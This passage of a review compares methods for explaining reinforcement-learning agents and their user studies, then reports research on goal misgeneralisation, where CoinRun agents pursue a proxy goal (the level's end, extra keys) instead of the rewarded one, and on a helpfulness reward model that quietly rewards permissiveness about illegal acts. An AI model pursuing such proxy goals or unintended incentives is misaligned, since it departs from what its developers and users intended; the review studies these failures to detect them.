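| Moments when the agent was most certain of its action | 14.6% |
| Random clips of normal runs | 4.0% |

People who saw the unfamiliar places did significantly better than the others, but hardly better than guessing. The other two groups had seen the agent only where it usually succeeded, and one of the wrong videos showed a policy that always succeeded, so many probably chose that one. Frost and colleagues noticed that people tended to assume an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. In a second task, 57 people predicted whether the agent would succeed or fail, and their accuracy did not differ significantly among the three kinds of clip (69.0%, 64.1% and 63.2%).

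These clips could complement an Experiential Explanation because they show what the agent does in places it seldom visits, though they don't explain why. The experiment's grid was simple enough for the researchers to program an explorer that covered it evenly, an advantage that larger environments would not offer.

### Redrawing the scene

*GANterfactual-RL* describes a program that draws a situation in which the agent would have acted differently. In its example, Pacman does not take the shortest path to a pill, and a viewer cannot tell whether the agent is avoiding a ghost or has failed to recognise the path. The altered picture has no ghost, and the agent would then go straight to the pill, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost. For the stairs robot, the equivalent would be a picture of the same floor without the stairs.

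The method adapts StarGAN, a type of neural network that redraws a picture from one category to fit another. Here the categories are the agent's actions. The program runs the agent, sorts the game screens by the action it chose and uses them to train two networks:

- The generator redraws a screen to fit a different action. It must also be able to turn the new screen back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.
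- The discriminator judges whether a screen looks real and which action goes with it.

This requires only screens and actions, not access to the inside of the agent. But the generator is trained to satisfy the discriminator, which only imitates the agent's choices. When the researchers gave the finished pictures to five agents, the agents took the intended action in only 46% to 70% of cases. That was much better than the 17% to 28% of an earlier method, but many of the pictures were still false explanations. A program could run the agent on each picture and discard the failures. The researchers' own check was somewhat artificial, because the agents normally receive the last four frames of the game, but the researchers gave them the altered frame four times, as if nothing on the screen were moving.

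In the user study, 81 people saw five situations for each of three Pacman agents with different rewards, and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy. They could score one point per agent. The average score was 1.65 out of 3 with the new pictures, 1.18 with pictures from the earlier method and 0.80 with no altered pictures. Scores with the new pictures were significantly higher than with the earlier method's pictures (p = 0.038) or with no altered pictures (p = 0.001).

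Exclusions may have exaggerated this difference. The researchers recruited 30 people per group and excluded seven from the group with the new pictures, but none from the group without explanations. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the explanations, and this rule could not apply to people who had none. The study may therefore have compared the more attentive members of one group with everyone in the other.

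The pictures did not help people choose the best agent for scoring points or for surviving, and did not make them more satisfied. Some complained about visual flaws in the pictures.

### Situations the agent could reach

Two pictures can look similar even though an agent would need many moves to get from one situation to the other. If a picture shows the robot on the far side of a wall, only a few pixels have changed, but the robot may have a long way to go. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search for altered states by following the agent's possible actions from the current state. Their program builds a tree of these actions, keeps the states in which the agent would choose the user's action and picks the one with the lowest cost:

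cost = α × length + β × improbability + γ × uncertainty

Length is the number of actions needed to reach the state. Improbability is low if the agent would probably take those actions on its own. Uncertainty is the chance that random events will prevent the result. The weights of the three parts are α, β and γ. Including improbability prevents explanations that are true but misleading. Suppose an agent needs a key to open a door and always prefers the blue key to the red one. "It would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key" may be true, but it describes something this agent would not do.

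RACCER needs access to the environment to try actions, and it sometimes finds no suitable state. It found one for 75.4% of cases in one test environment and 80.75% in the other. In 152 of the 200 failures, a well-trained agent would never have taken the action. Those failures are understandable, but users may ask "why not?" about such actions.

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in a grid game in which an agent clears trees and walls to shoot a dragon. The 121 participants left after filtering saw ten situations for each of two agents, with altered states alongside, and then predicted the agent's action in ten new situations. People with RACCER's explanations were right 76.19% of the time, compared with 70.94% for people with GANterfactual-RL's (p = 0.0185 in a one-sided test), a difference of about half a question in ten. The study had no group without explanations,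 so we cannot tell from it whether either method helped.

Participants also had to say which of the two agents would finish at a lower cost and which would finish faster. The RACCER group was right 53.17% of the time and the other group 58.62%, both fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing.

RACCER is restricted to reachable states, so it can change a situation only through the agent's actions and chance events. The stairs robot cannot install a gate, so RACCER cannot show its owner what the robot would do if there were one. Gajcin and Dusparic criticise GANterfactual-RL for altering things outside the agent's control, such as trees and walls, but alterations of that kind may be the most useful to someone deciding what to change in her house.

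### The kitchen the agent expected

Singh and colleagues, from the same Georgia Tech group as Experiential Explanations, want to show users what they could change. Their method has three steps:

1. The user names the action she wanted.
2. The agent's world model predicts the state that this action would have led to.
3. A second model, the reverse world model, works backwards from that state to a picture of what the surroundings should have been like for the agent to take the action.

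The reverse model trains alongside the agent on the same experience, with the rewards removed and the order of events reversed. The method therefore suits agents that already learn with a world model, such as DreamerV3, which Singh and colleagues extended. It doesn't need named reward sources, so it could reveal the importance of something that carries no reward. In their opening example, the colour of a pallet matters to an agent without the user realising it, and influence predictors would not reveal this.

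Singh and colleagues tested the method with 70 people, who watched agents fail to make coffee, or make it inefficiently, in a modified version of Crafter. The recipes used odd ingredients, such as lava, so that participants couldn't work out the answer from common sense. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. Participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases, so a guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot, showing what the agent had expected.

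| What the researchers changed | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The difference was significant in every scenario. People with the explanations also reported more trust and less mental effort, and they took no longer to answer.

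These are large effects, but Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted the agents. They trained each one in an environment that never changed, so that an alteration would make it fail, because they needed failures in a simple world. The overfitting probably also made the explanations easier to use. A reverse model trained on only one layout will tend to reproduce that layout, and participants could then look for the difference between the two pictures. A plain picture of the original kitchen might have worked as well, but the control group received neither that nor any other rival explanation. If an agent were trained in many kitchens, its pictures might be harder to interpret because there would be no single layout to reproduce.

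The study also covered only diagnosis. Singh and colleagues suggest that users could then correct the agent by altering its environment, but they did not test this.

### Causes drawn by hand

A picture of a changed situation can show that an object matters while leaving the viewer to work out how. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with action influence models. A person draws a graph of causes and effects in which each arrow belongs to one of the agent's actions. For an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, the graph has nine variables and four actions. Building a supply depot increases the number of depots, which affects how many fighting units the agent can train. Those units can destroy enemy units and buildings, which brings the reward.

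The graph shows what affects what, but not by how much. While the agent trains, the program uses the agent's experience to learn equations for the size of each effect. For example, one equation uses the number of workers to estimate how many supply depots there will be after a building action.

To answer "Why not build barracks?", the program compares the chain of effects from the agent's action with the chain from the alternative and keeps the differences. In the paper's example, the agent has one supply depot, while the model's optimal number is three. The explanation is that the agent built a depot to have more depots, because its goal is to destroy more units and buildings. To keep explanations short, the program includes only the first and last links of a chain.

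In an action influence model, "influence" means the effect of an action on the state of the world, whereas in an influence predictor it means how strongly a source of reward bears on a state or action. If the designer of the stairs robot removed the penalty for falling, a newly trained stairs predictor would learn only zeros, because falling would no longer change the robot's reward. An action influence model could still include the fact that a step up brings the robot closer to the stairs, since that depends on the building. With the penalty in place, the influence predictor links the short route to the penalty but doesn't represent the slippery floor or anything else that causes a fall.

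This difference matters for the Crafter participants who could follow what Jade was doing but not why. A list of influences might contain wood, a table and a pickaxe. A causal graph could also show that the table requires wood and the pickaxe requires the table, but someone has to know these connections and draw them correctly before training starts.

Madumal and colleagues tested their models by using the models' equations to predict the agent's next action. With simple linear equations, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II but only 56.9% of the time for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous actions the method handles poorly.

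They then divided 120 people equally among four groups. Participants watched clips of the game, and those with explanations could ask "why?" and "why not?" questions. Everyone then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a right answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal, in outline | 10.90 |
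| Causal, with detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The outline version was significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than a list of relevant variables (p = 0.034). The detailed version was not significantly better than either. Without an explanation, people scored little more than the 8 points they would have got by always answering "I don't know". None of the explanations significantly affected trust.

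### Why the scores do not form a ranking

The scores of 64.9% for reverse world models, 76.2% for RACCER and 85.7% for Experiential Explanations in MiniGrid are not directly comparable. A guess had a 6% chance of being right in the coffee study, which tested reverse world models, and a 25% chance of getting both MiniGrid rooms right. People without an explanation scored 26.5% in the coffee study and 55.0% in the MiniGrid study, while the RACCER study had no such group.

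The methods' gains over their control groups are not directly comparable either. The gain was 38 percentage points in the coffee study and 31 in MiniGrid, but one task was to find a tampered object and the other was to predict a turn. The control groups also had different information, and the agents were not equally predictable.

*GANterfactual-RL* compares its participants' score, given as 50% of the maximum, with 37% in a study of saliency maps and 60% in Septon and colleagues' study of reward decomposition. It concludes that its counterfactual images came within 10 percentage points of reward decomposition. Its participants averaged 1.65 out of 3, which is 55%, not the 50% it reports. More importantly, they had to pick the right object from a list of six, while Septon and colleagues' participants compared two rewards at a time. Random choices would succeed about 10% of the time in the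 first task, if every choice of one or two objects were equally likely, and 33% in the second.

Comparisons within a study are more informative. In such comparisons, COViz and reward bars worked better together than apart, and RACCER had a small advantage over GANterfactual-RL in one grid game. No published study seems to have tested Experiential Explanations against any of the methods described here. Gyevnar and Towers call for standard benchmarks to make such comparisons possible, and Towers and colleagues' Ms. Pacman study shows how one might work. The results might still not carry over to harder tasks. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* notes that researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

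### Choosing by the question

To see where the upper route leads, the stairs robot's owner could use COViz, provided that it used her choice as the alternative instead of the agent's second-best action. To learn which danger or goal makes the routes differ, she needs an explanation that names sources of reward, such as an Experiential Explanation or reward bars.

If someone wants to know what to change in the house, an altered picture is more direct, and they can test it by making the change. A causal graph suits longer tasks in which one step makes the next possible. Someone deciding whether to use the robot in another building would learn more from clips of it in unfamiliar places.

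| Method | Question it answers | What it needs | Participants | Task and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues' Experiential Explanations | Which reward sources separate the agent's path from mine? | Named reward sources, predictors trained with the agent, a simulator | 81 (MiniGrid); 96 (Crafter) | Predict the agent's choices: 85.7% got both rooms right, 55.0% without explanation; in Crafter, 71.9% against 34.4% |
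| Amitai and colleagues' COViz | What would have happened after another action? | A simulator that can rewind, the agent's values | 115; 49 | Identify the agent's priorities: 42% and 40%; with reward bars added, 64% and 63% |
| Frost and colleagues' trajectories | What would the agent do somewhere unfamiliar? | An environment to run the agent in, an explorer | 30; 57 | Recognise its behaviour: 36.4%, against 14.6% and 4.0% with other clips; predict success: no significant difference |
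| *GANterfactual-RL* | What would the scene look like if the agent acted differently? | Many screens labelled with the agent's actions | 81 | Name the key object for three agents: 1.65 out of 3, against 0.80 without altered pictures |
| Gajcin and Dusparic's RACCER | Which reachable situation would lead to the other action? | Access to the environment, the agent's Q-values | 121 | Predict the next action: 76.2%, against 70.9% with GANterfactual-RL |
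| Singh and colleagues' reverse world model | What should the surroundings have been like? | An agent with a world model, a second model trained in reverse | 70 | Find the cause of a failure: 64.9%, against 26.5% without explanation |
| Madumal and colleagues' action influence models | How does this action lead to the goal? | A hand-drawn causal graph, equations learned during training | 120 | Predict the next action: 10.90 out of 16, against 8.53 without explanation |

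## Would the method work on larger agents and on learned rewards?

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested Experiential Explanations in two small game worlds, MiniGrid and Crafter. In both, the agent picks from a short list of actions, most steps bring no reward, and the designer names the sources of reward in advance. The researchers leave continuous environments, robotics and multi-agent systems to future work.

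Crafter's single map made the task easier, because the agent could find everything it needed in a limited number of steps. Training still took about nine million steps.

### A list, a training run and a network for each source

The designer has to divide the reward into sources that mean something to the user. This is easy for Alabdulkarim and colleagues' example of a coffee-making robot, which gains reward for getting a clean mug, hot milk and coffee, and loses reward for adding salt. The division limits what an explanation can contain. In MiniGrid, a single predictor covers all dangerous objects. In a house, such a predictor could not show whether the agent took a detour to avoid the stairs or a hot stove.

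Influence predictors also need the agent's experience from training, because a robot that has learned to avoid the stairs no longer falls. Anyone who buys the trained robot would need the maker's records of its early falls.

The third difficulty is computation. Each of Crafter's fifteen predictors used the same type of network as the agent. For a language model with billions of parameters, a full-sized network for each source would require a great deal of computation. One extra network with a separate output per source would require less. It would still leave the agent unchanged, but an error in the shared part of the network could distort several influence values at once.

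### Rewards at every step

Many robots receive a dense reward, meaning some reward at almost every step, typically a small penalty for the energy used. Under the MiniGrid update rule, the energy predictor would drop the minus sign and describe an imagined agent that tries to use as much energy as possible. If the largest penalty is 0.1 per step and γ is 0.99, running the motors at full power forever gives a discounted total of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. The imagined agent could do this from nearly anywhere, so every route would have an energy influence of about 10. The program would then leave energy out of the explanation, even if the robot chose its route to save energy.

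Rewards for progress cause a different error. Suppose a robot gets +1 for each step towards its goal and −1 for each step away, so that pacing back and forth earns nothing overall. Once the program takes absolute values, every step of the pacing earns 1. Since the pacing can go on indefinitely, it is worth more than walking to the goal.

Predictors like Crafter's, which follow the agent's real behaviour, would avoid both errors if they kept the signs, as the health predictor does. The explanations might still be dull. For MacGlashan and colleagues' walking robot, the reward for moving forward had the most influence almost throughout, which few users need to be told.

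### Continuous movement and several agents

A robot arm's action is a set of motor forces, and each force can take any value within a range. The MiniGrid rule needs the highest influence value among all the next actions, which a program cannot find here by checking every action. The Crafter version avoids this problem because its predictors estimate the values of states rather than actions, and PPO can train agents with continuous actions.

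The user's question is harder to adapt. "Why didn't you go round the left of the table?" describes a route, which a program would have to turn into hundreds of motor commands before it could simulate the result. The comparison would also need to cover more steps. Crafter's local explanations look at five steps beyond the disputed action, which is only a quarter of a second for a robot that receives 20 commands a second.

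With several agents, the outcome of the user's alternative depends on how the others respond. If the stairs robot had gone up, a second robot might have stopped to let it pass or blocked its way, so the simulation needs a policy for every agent. The other agents' behavior also changes as they learn, so old records in a predictor's buffer would be out of date.

### The coin at the end of the level

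Influence predictors learn from the rewards that an agent received in training, but the agent may have learned to pursue something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent still played competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carry over to the new setting but the intended goal does not.

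The agent's results can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right picks up many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests even this small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues did not test influence predictors on CoinRun, so we can only infer how the predictors would behave there. The game has one source of reward, so it would need one predictor, labelled "coin". If this predictor were trained as the Crafter predictors are, it would learn from the same reward and the same experience as the agent's critic, so it would effectively be a second critic.

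Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels. It assigned much higher values at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. A coin predictor would probably learn the same thing, because the coin and the wall stood together in every training level and the data gave it no way to tell them apart.

A made-up level shows what this would do to an explanation. The wall is 20 moves away, and someone has put the coin on a ledge 5 moves away. The agent runs under the ledge to the wall, and the user asks why it did not go for the coin. With MiniGrid's update rule and averaging, and γ at 0.95, the average coin influence would be:

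| What the "coin" predictor has learned to track | User's path, to the coin | Agent's path, to the wall |
|---|---|---|
| The place beside the wall | 4.19 | 6.42 |
| The coin itself | 9.05 | 7.36 |

If the predictor tracks the place beside the wall, MiniGrid's goal template would produce the explanation that the path to the coin is less influenced by the coin. The user can see the coin, so she would know that this is nonsense. In an ordinary level, she would have no such warning, because "It went right to get the coin" would sound correct and would accurately predict the agent's next moves.

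If the predictor tracks the coin itself, the user's path has the higher influence, and neither of the MiniGrid templates covers that case. A program could usefully warn the user that their path looks better for every reward on the list, which would mean the agent is either pursuing something not on the list or playing badly.

Usually, though, the experience that would let a predictor learn about the coin would also let the agent learn about it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level later found them anywhere in the level. Without such variety, the agent may barely represent the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh and Nguyen found signs that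 their CoinRun agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all.

Because influence predictors are separate networks, a designer could train them on extra levels that aren't used to train the agent. A disagreement between predictor and agent would reveal that the agent had learned the wrong goal. But a designer who thought to make levels with the coin moved would probably just retrain the agent on them.

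### An actor that runs past its critic

Even a predictor that agrees with the critic can misdescribe what the agent does. Langosco and colleagues replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through. The critic's value was highest just before the wall, so an agent following the critic would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the place beside the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

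This makes it less reassuring that the Crafter predictors closely matched their agent's critic, with an error of 3.13%. In CoinRun, predictors that matched the critic perfectly would still have described the actor wrongly.

The Crafter agent also trained under conditions that can produce a mistaken goal. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. Crafter's single map also kept the diamond in one place. The agent's varied starting points would have prevented it from learning a simple direction, but it may have learned to go to a particular place instead of looking for a diamond. All nine runs that produced the 3.13% used the same map, so they could not distinguish these two goals.

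An agent can also come to value something that gives no reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a game where it needed keys to open chests, and rewarded it only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. When they tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. An Experiential Explanation would mention chests but not keys, because keys were not a source of reward.

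### Rewards learned from human judgements

A game's designer knows which events give reward, but developers of language models often use a reward that is learned rather than specified by hand. They collect human judgements of which answers are better, train a network called a reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a single number that isn't broken down by source, so influence predictors have no separate sources to track.

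A person can probe a learned reward function by comparing the rewards it gives two courses of action. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* describes a program that takes part of an agent's path, builds an alternative from the same starting state, and shows the average reward for each. If a car gets +4 for driving straight and +2 for swerving towards the next lane, the user may guess that the reward function penalises swerving. The program looks for pairs that do well on six criteria, including a large difference in reward, similar paths and short length.

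The researchers tested this on one learned reward function, in a grid world where a player rescues people from a burning building. The reward function came from 1,000 demonstrations by a trained agent, not from human judgements. No people read the explanations either. The researchers used a neural network in place of human users, trained it on 800 pairs of paths, and had it predict the rewards for new ones. Its predictions correlated with the actual rewards at 0.60 or less, so they accounted for at most about 36% of the variation.

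The pairs do not identify any source of reward. In the test, the researchers gave the network 46 hand-written features, such as the time spent using an item, to make up for this. A human user would have to think of the possible sources herself.

### Recovering the list from a language model's training

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, try to recover the missing list. Their program, Obj-Disco, needs the reward scores and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the language model saved during training. It assumes that a simple combination of a few objectives can approximate the score:

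reward for an answer ≈ w₁ × objective₁ + w₂ × objective₂ + …

This is the simplest version, a weighted sum. Each objective is a short description in plain English, such as "increase response length", and another language model scores each answer against it from 0 to 1. The program builds the list one objective at a time:

1. It finds prompts for which the current list explains the reward worst.
2. A language model reads the answers to those prompts from successive checkpoints and suggests what has been changing.
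3. The program picks the suggestion that most reduces the unexplained reward.
4. It keeps that objective only if several language models score answers consistently with its description, and if the scores follow a predictable trend over the course of training.

The last check requires the objective to be reflected in changes in the model's behaviour as well as in its reward. Influence predictors have no equivalent check, and a "coin" objective would fail such a check if the agent's tendency to seek coins never increased.

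To test a list, Chen and colleagues train a fresh model on it and score that model's answers with the original reward. They divide its average score by that of a model trained on the original reward, and call the result Model-Fit. Obj-Disco consistently scored above 90% with two language models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, on tasks that included summarising posts and holding conversations. Some tests used rewards that the researchers had built from three known objectives, and others used publicly available reward models.

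Model-Fit can make a list look better than it is. Suppose a model scores 8 before training, 10 after training on the original reward, and 9 after training on the list. Model-Fit is then 90%, although training on the list produced only half the improvement. A simpler method, which asks a language model for the whole list at once, sometimes came close to Obj-Disco's score, but its results varied much more.

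The program's most useful result concerns an unwanted incentive. Chen and colleagues trained a model with a public reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. One of the objectives that Obj-Disco found was to "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". Its weight was 0.08, compared with 0.35 for specific, clear advice and 0.27 for longer answers. The researchers repeated the search 34 times with each method and had a language model flag any misaligned objectives:

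| Method | Searches that found a misaligned objective |
|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | 58.8% |
| Choosing from a fixed list of 15 objectives | 44.1% |
| Choosing from a fixed list of 3 objectives | 23.5% |
| Generating objectives in batches and filtering them | 20.6% |
| Asking for the whole list at once, with few examples | 5.9% |
| Asking for the whole list at once | 0% |

A single search would therefore miss the problem about four times in ten. Obj-Disco beat the fixed list of 15 by only five searches out of 34, so a list may do nearly as well if its writer has thought of the right dangers. The percentages also don't show how often the method would wrongly flag a harmless reward model.

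Chen and colleagues also ran two studies with people. In the first, participants read sample answers and chose which of four objectives they illustrated. They were right 39.9% of the time with samples Obj-Disco selected and 25.5% with random samples, where chance was 25%. In the second, participants saw an answer from the original trained model and picked the most similar of four alternatives. They chose the answer from the model trained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the next best. Both results favour Obj-Disco, but participants in the first study still chose the wrong objective most of the time.

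### Influence predictors for a language model

Neither of these studies of learned rewards used influence predictors, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested theirs only in the two games. The robot-training system in *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* already keeps a separate value estimate for each reward component, so it would be a natural starting point for robots.

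For a language model, a list like Obj-Disco's could supply the labels. Suppose that a user asks why the model wrote a long answer instead of a short one. With the three weights above and some made-up scores, the comparison would be:

| Objective | Weight | Long answer | Short answer | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, clear advice | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.035 |
| Permissiveness | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
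| Length | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.162 |

Length accounts for 0.162 of the 0.197 total difference, so the model would gain far more from the extra words than from any improvement in the advice.

This comparison needs no predictor, because both answers are complete. A predictor would be useful for questions about an unfinished answer, such as why the model opened with a warning. It would estimate from the first sentence how the finished answer will score on each objective. A program could also find this out by having the model complete the answer many times with and without the warning and scoring the results, so the predictor's main advantage would be speed. The predictor would need a discount factor close to 1, since the reward arrives only when the answer is finished. With MiniGrid's 0.5, it would show practically no influence for an opening sentence.

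The weights can cleanly divide the reward among the objectives only if their contributions add up. Chen and colleagues also allow more complicated combinations, in which the effect of length might depend on how specific the advice is, so no single number would measure the effect of length alone. Any part of the reward that the list doesn't capture would have no label and would be missing from any explanation built from the list.
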